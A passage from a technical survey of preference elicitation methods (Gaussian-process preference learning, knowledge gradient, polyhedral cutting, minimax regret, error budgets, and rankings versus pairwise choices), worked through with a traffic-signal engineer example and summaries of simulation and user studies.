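The linear mean and the virtual comparisons both led the program to better options in the early queries. But a program that kept the linear mean throughout eventually performed worse than one that used a zero mean from the start. The virtual comparisons didn't have this drawback. The best combination used virtual comparisons throughout, with a linear mean for the first five queries and a zero mean after that.

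The linear mean helps at first because the estimate for a profile unlike any the engineer has seen stays close to the prior mean. The program therefore begins with profiles that do well on most objectives, rather than almost at random, as it does when a zero mean makes all unfamiliar profiles look equally good. The linear mean later becomes a handicap because the estimate still returns to equal weights wherever the program has no answers. For example, an engineer who puts a weight of 0.7 on car delay likes setting B best, but equal weights rank B below A and C, so the program may keep returning to the wrong part of the list. Virtual comparisons assume only that more is better, which is true of every simulated user.

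The test doesn't show how the techniques perform when people make frequent errors. Dropping the linear mean after five queries is a rule of thumb, and Zintgraf and colleagues say they would like a more principled rule.

Later work supports the general idea. Huber and colleagues added 64 random virtual pairs in which one profile was at least as good as the other on every objective, and found modest but consistent gains. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) instead builds the assumption that improving an objective never lowers utility into the slopes of the Gaussian process, but warns that this flexible model may need more answers.

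Wang and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with eight small neural networks whose weights are all positive, so their output never falls when an objective improves. They measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. In simulations on six test problems, the networks did better than a Gaussian process. Without the restriction to positive weights they did worse, but still better than the Gaussian process, so the restriction explains only part of their advantage. When the true utility was linear, a plain linear model did slightly better than the networks.

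### The knowledge gradient and other recent methods

Expected improvement considers only how good the new option might be. But an answer about A and C also changes the estimate for B, and that may be the most useful thing about it. The *knowledge gradient* measures how much the program expects its highest estimate to rise after the next answer:

KG(a, b) = P(a over b) × M(a over b) + P(b over a) × M(b over a) − M.

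M is the highest estimated utility now, and M(a over b) is the highest estimate after the engineer chooses a over b. For the first question about the three traffic settings, M is 0 and either answer is equally likely. The kernel values given earlier produce this table, which names the setting with the highest estimate after each answer:

| Question | Highest estimate if the first option wins | Highest estimate if the second wins | Knowledge gradient |
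|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.50 (A) | 0.50 (B) | 0.50 |
| B or C? | 0.35 (B) | 0.45 (A) | 0.40 |
| A or C? | 0.31 (A) | 0.42 (B) | 0.36 |

The program should start with A and B, the two settings that differ most.

To calculate this, the program needs the average utilities after an answer it has not yet received. Wu and Gardner show that these averages have an exact formula, the same one that gave 0.31 for A above. Earlier researchers thought they had to approximate the averages because the posterior is no longer normal. The calculation is exact only for the next answer, and it still starts from an approximate posterior.

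The usual substitute had been the *expected utility of the best option*, E[max(u(a), u(b))], which favours pairs in which the better option is likely to be very good. It selects the same pair as the knowledge gradient if the next answer is error-free. When errors are likely, it tends to select two options so similar that the answer is nearly random.

Wu and Gardner compared the methods on six artificial functions with two to seven dimensions, using 20 random starts and between 108 and 128 answers per run. They set the noise so that comparisons among the top 1% of options were wrong 10% of the time in one experiment and 30% in the other. The knowledge gradient did best on five of the six functions at the lower error rate and outperformed nearly all the alternatives at the higher one. A version of expected improvement, an older method, was also competitive despite having no adjustment for comparisons.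 In a separate example without errors, the knowledge gradient did slightly worse than its substitute, with a remaining utility gap of 0.0191 compared with 0.0182, because it assumed more noise than there was.

Huber and colleagues tested a method closer to the Amsterdam program, with three to nine objectives and 50 questions after an initial random set. Errors in 15% or 30% of comparisons among the best options slowed the program's progress, but its recommendations kept improving. It usually did better when it modelled utility as a function of the objectives rather than of the underlying design settings, which were often more numerous. It could also end with a short menu instead of one recommendation. Larger menus helped most when the program had few answers or noisy ones.

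Searching the whole space becomes inefficient when there are many settings to adjust. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Laplace approximation but searches near options the person already likes. This reduced the total utility lost during the search on difficult problems with many dimensions, while methods that search the whole space remained competitive on smoother and smaller problems.

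Ryzhov's theory gives an idea of how much less information a comparison provides than a noisy numerical score. For one class of fairly smooth functions, the upper bound on regret shrinks as n^(−1/4) after n comparisons and as n^(−3/8) after n scores, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, or about six times as many scores. A program may do much better than these bounds in practice. The bounds also don't account for people giving less reliable scores than comparisons.

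Computing time is rarely a problem when estimating one person's utility function. The time Chu and Ghahramani's method takes grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, which is manageable for a few dozen. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) considers Gaussian processes less suitable for training language models, where there are far more answers and dimensions.

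### What the method assumes about the person

The probit formula assumes that errors are independent and that σ is the same for every option and at all times. These assumptions fail if the engineer grows tired, finds some displays harder to read than others, or occasionally presses the wrong button. With σ = 0.1 and a utility gap of 0.5, the probability of a wrong answer under the formula is about 1 in 5,000. If the engineer presses the wrong button in such a case, the program will move the two utilities much closer together, because the formula has no other way to account for the answer.

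*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* used a constant error rate of 10% in its main simulations, regardless of the gap in utility between the options, and also tried probit errors. Wang and colleagues consider a constant rate too simple because people make more mistakes when options are close in utility. Both kinds of error seem likely in practice, and a model could include both by adding a small chance of a random answer to the probit formula.

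The kernel adds the assumption that utility changes smoothly. If the engineer's utility drops suddenly at the tram delay that makes passengers miss their connections, a squared exponential kernel with a width of 10 seconds would spread the drop over many seconds and undervalue settings just short of the drop. Huber and colleagues, and Wu and Gardner, both use a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions. A shorter width would also help, but the program would need more answers because each would affect its estimates for fewer profiles.

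The method also assumes that the engineer's utility function stays the same throughout the questions. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) warns that people may change their objective during the process, even when they only make pairwise comparisons. The standard model has no variable for time, so it gives answers from before and after such a change equal weight.

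## How are questions chosen so that few are needed?

A Gaussian process allows for utility functions of almost any shape and never rules one out completely. If the program can assume that utility is linear, a simpler approach is to keep the set of all weights that agree with the answers so far and choose each question to make that set much smaller. Surveys of this kind typically ask only about ten questions, to avoid tiring people (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*).

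### Halving the range of one weight

Suppose the program scores every signal setting from 0 to 1 on car traffic and on tram traffic, with 1 as the best score. It offers the engineer (0.8, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.7), with the score for cars first. If w is the weight on cars, choosing the first option shows that

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w).

This simplifies to 0.7w > 0.4, so w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The other choice would have shown that w is below 4/7.

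To halve the range, the program needs two options that tie at its midpoint. For example, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7) tie at w = 0.75, where a gain of 0.1 for cars is worth as much as 0.3 for trams. If the engineer's true weight is 0.7, five questions go like this:

| Question | Options tie at | True weight is | Remaining range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | above | 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | below | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1/4 |
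| 3 | 0.625 | above | 0.625 to 0.75 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | above | 0.6875 to 0.75 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | below | 0.6875 to 0.71875 | 1/32 |

The five answers locate the weight to within 1/32, and five more would locate it to within 1/1,024.

### Cutting a region of many weights

With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and with four they form a tetrahedron. Each answer cuts the region along a flat boundary. The program now has to choose the direction of the cut as well as its position.

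The marketing researchers Toubia, Hauser and Simester proposed an influential way of doing this in 2004, known as the polyhedral method. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) describe its steps in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*:

1. Find the region's *analytic centre*, the point at which the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest.
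2. Draw an ellipsoid around the region and find its longest axis, which shows roughly where the program knows least.
3. Find the two points where this axis meets the edge of the region. They represent two people who agree with every answer so far but have very different weights.
4. Offer the option that each of these two people would like best, considering only options whose utility at the centre stays below a common limit.
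5. Remove the part of the region that contradicts the answer.

Someone with the weights at the centre would be nearly indifferent between the two options, so either answer removes about half of the region.

With two objectives, once the engineer has shown that w is above 4/7, the analytic centre is the value of w that maximises w(1 − w)(w − 4/7). This is about 0.81, slightly above the midpoint of 0.79, because the product still includes the factor w for the old boundary at 0. The analytic centre is useful because a computer can find it quickly even with many objectives and many answers.

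Wei and colleagues point out that the method works very well in practice but isn't guaranteed to converge. Successive cuts can be almost parallel, so the region may keep getting thinner without getting shorter. In their own version, they find the smallest ball that encloses the region and make a round of cuts through its centre, at right angles to one another. With N objectives, each round has N − 1 cuts and multiplies the ball's radius by at most √(1 − 1/(N − 1)).

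For six objectives, this guarantees a reduction of only about 11% for every five questions. If the program starts with only the constraints that the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, then by the formula it may need up to 165 questions to bring the error below 0.05. The method usually does better than its guarantee, and in Wei and colleagues' tests on linear utilities it converged about as well as the original polyhedral method.

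The binary search of Ge and colleagues has a much smaller bound. It halves the region along one axis at a time until the weights are confined to a small cube. Six objectives require five axes, because the weights add up to 1. If each side of the cube is at most 2ε/√5, its centre is within ε of every corner. For ε = 0.05, the sides must be shorter than 0.045, which takes about five halvings per axis, or 25 questions.

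Under linear utility, a cut depends only on the difference between the two options, so the program can present the same cut using different pairs. In an example from Wei and colleagues, comparing (5, 3, 4) with (4, 4, 4) makes the same cut as comparing (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) with (6.3, 5.8, 6.1). The round numbers are easier to compare, while the others may look more like real products. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid extreme profiles, such as one that does well on a single objective and scores zero on the rest. Their cutting method starts from a profile proportional to the weights at the analytic centre and moves a short distance in opposite directions to get the two options. With two objectives and equal weights at the centre, the person chooses between (0.81, 0.59) and (0.59, 0.81).

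### Asking only what affects the recommendation

If the program only has to recommend one policy from a list, it may not need precise weights. *Minimax regret*, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed for this purpose in the 2000s, measures how wrong a recommendation could still be. The largest possible regret of an option x is

MR(x) = max over w [ max over y of u(y) − u(x) ],

where w ranges over the weights that remain possible and y over the options on the list. The program recommends the option for which this number is smallest.

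Before any questions, the largest possible regret for the three settings in the table of delays is 10 for A (if only cars matter), 15 for B (if only trams matter) and 6 for C, so the program would recommend C. If the engineer then prefers A to C, A is the best setting for every remaining weight, so its largest regret falls to 0 and the questions can stop.

This guarantee holds only for the current list of settings. Suppose a supplier adds a setting with 50 seconds of car delay and 15 of tram delay. It is better than A for every w below 1/3, so the engineer could now lose up to 5 units of utility if A is recommended. A program with a precise estimate of the weights could evaluate the new setting without asking more questions.

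Vayanos and colleagues extend this worst-case reasoning to the choice of questions. For each possible question, their robust method considers every answer the person might give and finds the recommendation with the best guarantee after that answer. It then asks the question whose worst answer leaves the best guarantee:

max over questions, min over answers, max over recommendations, min over weights, of u.

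The guarantee can be a minimum level of utility, as in this formula, or a maximum level of regret. For the three settings, the two versions give these results:

| Question | Guaranteed utility after the worst answer | Largest regret after the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | −32.0 | 1.2 |
| A or C? | −32.5 | 2.5 |
| B or C? | −31.5 | 2.3 |

A program that guarantees utility would ask about B and C, while one that limits regret would ask about A and B. Neither would ask about A and C. That question would settle the matter immediately if the engineer chose A, but choosing C would leave more uncertainty than the worst answer to either of the other questions. Vayanos and colleagues also found that the best questions depend on the criterion.

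Ideally, the program would plan in advance which question to ask after each possible sequence of answers, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of questions. Vayanos and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their adaptive version therefore solves a series of simpler problems, one after each answer. Another version fixes all the questions beforehand, for interviews without a computer or for comparing several people's answers.

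In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) choose each question by looking only one question ahead. The calculation involves no randomness, so a program can work out the next question for every possible series of answers before the interview. For ten questions with three possible answers each (either option, or indifferent), this requires calculating up to 29,524 questions.

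The robust method outperformed earlier methods in Vayanos and colleagues' simulations. Johnston and colleagues, who later tested it on real people, report that asking questions at random came second in those simulations, ahead of more elaborate methods. The elaborate methods probably did worse because they aim to estimate the weights, whereas the simulations judged them by their final recommendations.

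### Sieving a list of candidates

Zilberstein and colleagues want a utility function that remains useful when the list of policies changes, so they need the weights themselves. They found that cutting through the analytic centre works quickly at first but can stall when the required precision is very high. Their hybrid algorithm therefore adds a second phase, adapted from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025).

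Cohen-Addad and colleagues study how to find the best item on a very long list with few comparisons. Their *sieving* procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the list.
2. Ask the person to compare items in the sample until it is fully ranked.
3. Delete every item on the whole list that must be worse than the winner of the sample, given that ranking.
4. Repeat until only a few items are left, then rank those directly.

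The third step reduces the number of questions by inferring preferences from earlier answers without asking anything new. If the engineer prefers (0.8, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.7), gaining 0.3 for cars is worth losing 0.4 for trams. Under linear utility, half of that trade must also be worthwhile, so the engineer must prefer (0.8, 0.3) to (0.65, 0.5).

If the sample is large enough, each round deletes at least half of the list on average. The sample size needed depends on the *conic dimension* k, the length of the longest sequence of items in which how each new item compares with the first can never be inferred from the ranking of the earlier ones. The procedure takes on the order of k log k log M comparisons for a list of M items, so doubling the list adds about one round.

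Zilberstein and colleagues find a person's weights by searching for that person's favourite among hypothetical profiles whose squared scores add up to 1. Among these, linear utility is highest for the profile whose scores are proportional to the person's weights. For instance, someone who cares about cars and trams in the ratio 3 to 4 likes (0.6, 0.8) best, so finding that profile reveals the ratio.

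The hybrid algorithm first asks up to T questions, each of which cuts the remaining region through its analytic centre, and stops if the region becomes small enough. Otherwise, it lists profiles that cover every possible direction closely enough to meet the target error. It takes the profile closest to the centre of the region as its provisional best and deletes every profile that could not beat it under any remaining weights. It then sieves the rest, using the earlier cuts to delete more profiles in each round. For six objectives and a target error of 0.05, the list starts with millions of profiles, but a computer can run the deletion tests on all of them in seconds.

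For d objectives, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions is at most on the order of

d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) + T.

With d = 6 and ε = 0.05, the first term is about 930, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. This would be far too many for a person, but the algorithm needed many fewer in simulation. Zilberstein and colleagues tested the methods with six objectives on the same 20 random weight vectors for each accuracy target. The simulated person made no errors, and each method could ask at most 250 questions:

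| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Random questions | Did not reach the target within 250 questions |
| Sieving alone | More than 100 questions for the stricter targets |
| Cutting through the analytic centre | Up to around 50 questions |
| Hybrid | Fewer than cutting alone, sieving alone or minimax regret |
| Binary search on each axis | About the same as the hybrid |

Random questions did badly here, although they came second in the simulations by Vayanos and colleagues. The tasks differ, and a program can recommend a good option from a list without knowing six weights precisely. The hybrid beats binary search only when the answers contain errors.

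### What one wrong answer does

If the engineer in the five-question example answers the first question wrongly and the others correctly, the program rules out every weight above 0.5, including the true value, 0.7. Every later question has a tie point below 0.5, so the engineer's correct answers all push the estimate upwards. The program ends with a range from 0.469 to 0.5 and reports the weight to within 1/32, but its estimate is off by about 0.22.

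A mistake on the fifth question would do much less harm, leaving a range of 0.719 to 0.75 and an estimate that is off by 0.03. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) pointed out that early mistakes also affect which questions follow. Mistakes are hard to avoid because the question that best divides the region is one whose options are nearly equal in value under the current estimate. As the estimate improves, the options in these questions become nearly equal in value to the person too.

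One repair is to cut with a *margin*. If the engineer prefers x to y, the program concludes only that

u(x) − u(y) ≥ −δ

for some small δ. With δ = 0.07, choosing (0.8, 0.3) over (0.5, 0.7) shows that w is above 0.47 instead of 0.57. The margin protects against mistakes about options that differ in utility by no more than δ. If the first question in the example was (0.7, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.7), the options differ by 0.12 for an engineer with w = 0.7. The margin of 0.01 that Zilberstein and colleagues use would not be enough to keep the true weight.

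Vayanos and colleagues give the person an *error budget* instead. Each answer has its own error, and only the sum of the errors has a limit, Γ. The program keeps every set of weights that could have produced the answers within that limit. One answer can use up most of the budget, but the person cannot make a large error every time. Johnston and colleagues give the formula for the budget after k questions:

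Γ(k) = 2σ√k × erf⁻¹(2p − 1).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the person's errors, p is the probability that their total error stays within the budget, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which is commonly used to express normal probabilities. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the budget is 0.18 after one question and 0.57 after ten.

This would have kept the true weight from being excluded in the example. After the wrong first answer, a budget of 0.18 keeps every w up to 0.8. But the budget also makes a correct answer less informative. If the engineer had answered correctly, the program would have excluded only values below 0.2.

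Bertsimas and O'Hair limit the number of wrong answers instead of their size. If the program allows for one wrong answer among the five in the example, it keeps all weights from 0.44 to 1, which includes 0.7, but it needs many more questions to narrow that range. Vayanos and colleagues consider this too conservative, because it treats a mistake between two very different options as just as likely as one about a near-tie. Their objection is fair if people mostly make mistakes on close calls. But an engineer who presses the wrong button can make a large mistake, and a limit on the number of wrong answers handles this better than a limit on their total size.

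Sieving can also add up errors, because each deletion may rely on several answers. Suppose the engineer says that gaining 0.03 for cars is worth losing 0.04 for trams. The program could multiply this by ten and infer that gaining 0.3 is worth losing 0.4, but it would also multiply any error by ten. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore limit the sum of these multipliers to B, so that inference adds an error of at most Bδ. They use B = 4 and δ = 0.01, which gives 0.04. With this limit, the program may delete fewer profiles in each round, and the proven bound on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

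The tests used a simulated person whose comparison of two utilities was off by a random amount between −δ and δ. The target error was 0.05, and δ went up to 0.1. With δ at 0.1, someone with a weight of 0.6 on cars would choose wrongly between (0.81, 0.59) and (0.59, 0.81) more than one time in four. The noise degraded binary search most, and the hybrid had 30% less error.

The hybrid's error was still large, at up to about 0.35 with the most noise. This corresponds to an angle of roughly 20 degrees between the estimated and true weights, while the target allows about 3 degrees. The effect on decisions can be more modest. If the program could choose any profile whose squared scores add up to 1, its choice would achieve about 94% of the best possible utility. If it had to choose from a short list of real policies, the loss could be zero or much more than 6%.

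The simulated person in the test makes mistakes only when the options differ in utility by δ or less, so the test gives little evidence about people who are tired or press the wrong button. For them, a random utility model with a small chance of random answers may be safer, because it never completely rules out the true weights.

### Choosing questions about lotteries

Linear utility is often a poor assumption even for a single objective. To learn how much the engineer values each reduction in tram delay, the program can use the standard gamble, but it has to choose which delay to ask about. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) proposes asking about the outcome whose utility is least certain.

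Let 0 stand for the longest tram delay and 1 for no delay, with utilities of 0 and 1. Suppose each further reduction in delay is worth no more than the one before, and the utility curve never has a slope above 10. Before any answers, the utility of outcome 0.1 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, the widest range of any outcome. The program therefore asks the engineer to choose between outcome 0.1 for certain and a gamble with a 55% chance of outcome 1 and a 45% chance of outcome 0. If the engineer chooses the certain outcome, the utility of outcome 0.1 is at least 0.55. Otherwise, it is at most 0.55.

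Either answer halves the range at 0.1, and the assumptions about the curve can also narrow the range at other outcomes. An older method, random utility split, picks the outcome at random, so it might pick 0.7, whose utility must already be between 0.7 and 1.

Chen and colleagues prove that their method converges on the true utility curve. If L is the steepest slope allowed, the error before question m is below

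40L log₂(m)/m.

With L = 10, this bound stays above 1 until about the 4,900th question, so it guarantees nothing about an interview of normal length. But in the paper's numerical tests, the uncertainty fell much faster than with random utility split or a polyhedral method.

Wei and colleagues approach the same problem by dividing the utility curve into straight pieces. The unknowns are the rises in utility across the pieces. Like the weights in a linear utility, these rises are nonnegative and add to 1. The expected utility of any lottery is a weighted sum of them, so the program can use the same right-angled cuts as before. For a smooth curve, it gradually adds more pieces.

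But the questions become more complicated. A choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with two outcomes cannot produce every cut the method needs. The lotteries that Wei and colleagues construct can have an outcome at every point where a piece of the curve begins or ends, so for a curve with five pieces, the engineer may have to compare two lotteries with six outcomes each. Chen and colleagues keep the simpler format, which they consider easy to understand and answer.

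Both papers' proofs assume that people never make a mistake. A single wrong answer about a lottery can rule out the true utility curve, and neither guarantee includes a margin or an error budget to prevent this.

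## Is it better to ask for rankings than for choices between two options?

An engineer who ranks eight signal settings shows the program how every pair compares, but takes longer than one who chooses between two. Asking for rankings is therefore better only if the program learns more per minute of the engineer's time, not just per query.

### Four types of query

Zintgraf and colleagues compared four types of query. Each starts with two options, and the program then adds one new option at a time.

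In the pairwise version, the person compares each new option with the winner of the previous comparison and drops the loser. In the ranking version, the person keeps a ranked list and inserts each new option where it belongs. In the grouping version, the person picks a single best option and sorts the others into groups of decreasing quality. In the top-rank version, the person ranks only the best few options and leaves the rest in one unordered group. In every version except the pairwise one, the person may also rearrange earlier options.

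The estimator accepts only pairwise comparisons, so the program translates each answer into pairs. For eight settings it works like this:

| Query type | Pairs passed to the estimator | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Each newcomer against the winner so far | 7 |
| Full ranking | Each setting against the next one down | 7 |
| Grouping (a best setting, then groups of 3 and 4) | The best against each setting in the upper group, and each of those against each in the lower group | 3 + 12 = 15 |
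| Top three | First against second, second against third, third against each of the rest | 7 |

### How much a ranking contains

A full ranking of eight settings orders all 28 pairs. If the engineer's preferences are transitive, the seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking determine the other 21. There are 40,320 possible rankings, so one ranking can carry up to 15.3 bits of information, while seven choices between two options carry at most 7 bits.

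When the engineer compares each new setting with the previous winner, the amount of information gained depends on the order in which the settings appear. If every new setting beats the previous winner, seven answers give a full ranking. If the first setting beats all the others, the seven losers remain unordered, and the answers give no direct information about 21 of the 28 pairs. When the settings appear in random order and the engineer makes no errors, the answers determine the order of about 11 pairs on average.

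The program can identify the best of these settings without the order of the losers, but that order can help it choose what to show next. Suppose the engineer prefers setting C to both A and B. If utility is linear, the weight on car delay must then be between 0.5 and 0.69. If A comes second, the weight is below 0.6, and if B comes second, it is above 0.6. A ranking includes this information, which the chain of winners leaves out.

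The extra information takes the engineer some effort to provide. To insert a new setting into a list of seven, the engineer may have to compare it with the middle setting and then with two others. Building a list of eight this way takes up to 17 comparisons, although the program records only seven queries.

Neighbours in a ranking are also the options whose order the person is most likely to get wrong. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who ranked three to five options at a time. At one noise level, 15.4% of all pairs in the rankings were in the wrong order, compared with 23.6% of neighbouring pairs. A program that uses only neighbouring pairs therefore relies on the least reliable part of the ranking. Treating all 28 pairs as separate answers would also be a mistake, because one misjudged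 setting can put several pairs in the wrong order.

The *Plackett–Luce model* avoids both problems by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the earlier utilities for the three traffic settings, the engineer puts A first with probability 0.76 and then C ahead of B with probability 0.98, so the ranking A, C, B has a probability of about 0.75.

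### The simulation

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested the four query types on the simulated users described earlier, who had five objectives. They used both the earlier low noise level (σ = 0.01) and a high one (σ = 0.1), at which a person misjudges a utility gap of 0.1 about one time in four.

Pairwise queries did worst at both noise levels. With full ranking, grouping or top-rank queries, the program found good options in fewer queries and reached a higher final utility, and the advantage over pairwise queries was larger when noise was high. Full ranking generally did best, but under high noise it was not significantly better than the other two. Zintgraf and colleagues think full ranking helps because the order of the options below the favourite gives the program a better estimate of the whole utility function, so it selects better new options to show.

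Two features of the simulation favour rankings. It counts inserting a setting into a long list as one query, the same as choosing between two settings. The simulated person also judges every option again in each round. By the time the list has eight settings, they have given up to 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 judgements about neighbouring pairs, compared with seven in the pairwise version. Repeated judgements are especially useful when noise is high, but a real engineer would probably keep most of the earlier order.

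The result for grouping is also uncertain because nobody knows exactly how people form groups. Zintgraf and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

### One minute per query type

They then recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose among 50 job offers. The offers differed in salary, length of the probation period and the number of days a week the employee could work from home. Each participant spent one minute on each of three query types, in random order. (The study left out top-rank.)

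In one minute, participants answered about 15 pairwise queries but only 8 to 10 ranking or grouping queries. All three types led to offers of similar utility. Most participants found the effort acceptable for every type, although slightly more complained about ranking. They were most likely to feel the program understood them when answering pairwise queries. But they most often named ranking as the type they would want in a real decision tool, as did the two Amsterdam traffic experts. Participants liked grouping least.

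The two results are compatible, because a pairwise answer took about 4 seconds and a ranking answer 6 to 7.5. After a minute, someone answering pairwise queries had seen 16 offers, while someone ranking had seen 9 to 11 but had ordered all 36 to 55 pairs of them. Seeing more offers makes the program more likely to find a good one, while knowing the full order of fewer offers helps it choose the next one well. In this study the two advantages seem to have roughly cancelled out.

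The participants read a description of an imaginary person and answered as that person would, so the researchers could score the results against a known utility function. They didn't have to work out how much salary a day at home was worth to them. The study therefore shows how quickly people can use each interface, but not how well each one recovers their own preferences.

### Later studies that measured time

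Some later studies also take the person's time into account. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, taught a program to recognise which words have a positive connotation. They timed online workers on two tasks. In one, a worker picked the most positive of n words and labelled it as positive or negative. In the other, a worker ranked n words and marked where the positive ones ended. The average times were close to

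picking: 4.01 + 0.63n seconds

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n seconds.

They also used simulated workers, based on real people's scores for each word, to find how many queries the program needed to classify 75% of words correctly. Multiplying the two results gives the total time:

| Query | Time per query | Queries needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
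| Pick and label one of four words | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed less than half as many queries as picking, but slightly more time. Longer rankings looked better, since the paper estimates that ranking ten words gives the most information per second, while picking works best with three. But a different interface could change response times, and when Martín-Urcelay and colleagues changed their formulas for response time, the best query became a choice between two words.

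These figures may not carry over to the traffic engineer, who has to read up to 11 delays for each setting instead of a single word. The simulation also assumed that people judge a word equally well in a long list and a short one. In Grillo and Zappalà's simulation, by contrast, the share of reversed preferences rose from 18.7% with three options to 24.5% with five, because a larger set contains more pairs of options that are nearly equal in value. For people who are often inconsistent, they recommend small sets spread over more sessions.

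Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave ten experts equal time with two tools for training a simulated hopping robot. One tool showed pairs of video clips. The other showed an overview of all the clips and let the expert say that one group of clips was better than another, which produced several pairwise preferences at once. Each expert spent 21 minutes giving feedback with each tool:

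| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences given | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average score of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The group tool produced the better robot in seven of ten sessions, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Experts also found the tool harder to use. The overview may explain much of the difference in scores, because it let experts choose what to compare. In a separate simulation, Kompatscher and colleagues gave every method the same number of preferences. Comparing groups that the program had selected led to worse policies than pairwise comparisons, so a preference from a group judgement may be less useful than one from a direct comparison. As in the job study, the participants followed a rule they had been given, here to prefer the robot that moved further to the right.

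In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, 360 people each used one of six interfaces to improve either the summary of a news article or the colours of a photo, relying on their own judgement. A pairwise round was quicker than a ranking round, but the time per option was about the same. Plain ranking did not clearly improve the results.

The paper recommends an interface in which people place options on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", so that a ranking also shows how far apart the options are. For photos, the estimated utility reached was higher with this interface than with plain ranking or pairwise choice. For summaries, the paper's table of results shows no significant difference from plain ranking and a higher score for pairwise choice, although the paper reports the same advantage as for photos in its text. All these utilities are the program's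 own estimates, and participants were no more satisfied with this interface than with pairwise choice.

None of these studies measured how accurately each format recovers a person's own utility function in a given amount of time. Rankings of three to five options seem a reasonable default when people can take in the options quickly. The case for rankings is weaker when the options are complicated or people make many mistakes.

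### Allowing "too close to call"

Any of these formats can let the person declare a tie. A simple model assumes that the person does so when the two options seem to differ by less than some threshold. With σ = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.1, the model gives these probabilities:

| True difference in utility | Wrong if forced to choose | Wrong if ties are allowed | Declares a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 52% |
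| 0.1 | 24% | 8% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 0.2% | 8% |

A tie is evidence that two options are close in value, so a program that discards ties loses information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, were more common between models of similar quality. Leaving ties out made the differences between models look larger than they were.

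But people may also use the "equally good" button to avoid a difficult judgement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of visual quality, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across participants, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. They may have overlooked real differences, or their tastes may have been unusual. In the study with six interfaces, people who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" more often. A program could offer both buttons, since "equally good" suggests a small difference in utility and "I don't know" does not.

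### Asking for strength

Zintgraf and colleagues decided against asking how strong a preference is, because they considered the risk of misinterpreting the answers too high.

Grillo and Zappalà reduce this risk by having the program learn how each person expresses strength. The person ranks a few options and places blank cards between them to show how big each gap is. The model assumes only that larger gaps tend to get more cards. Across 768 simulated configurations, the better of their two methods identified the best option 50.2% of the time with the cards and 46.9% without them. The cards made almost no difference after one session, and they helped less when answers were noisy. Allowing up to 50 cards instead of five improved the results for a perfectly precise person, but not significantly for someone whose errors grew with the scale.

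Response times, which Jansen and colleagues used as a sign of preference strength, may help too. In simulations, *ResponseRank* (2025) used them to predict new choices more accurately.

### Picking the best and worst

*Best–worst scaling* asks for the best and worst options in a small set. With four options this settles five of the six pairs, as *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) points out, and leaves only the order of the two middle options unknown. *Beyond Labels* did not time this format, but its formulas allow a rough estimate if picking the worst word takes as long as picking the best:

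| Query | Time | Pairs settled | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 5.3 seconds | 1 | 5.3 |
| Best of four | 6.5 seconds | 3 | 2.2 |
| Best and worst of four | 13.1 seconds | 5 | 2.6 |
| Full ranking of four | 17.3 seconds | 6 | 2.9 |

Best–worst choices probably take less time than estimated, because the person has already read the words when picking the worst. Still, identifying the worst option in each set may add little if the goal is only to find the best policy. Picking the best of four looks more efficient for that purpose, at least when the options are as easy to read as single words.

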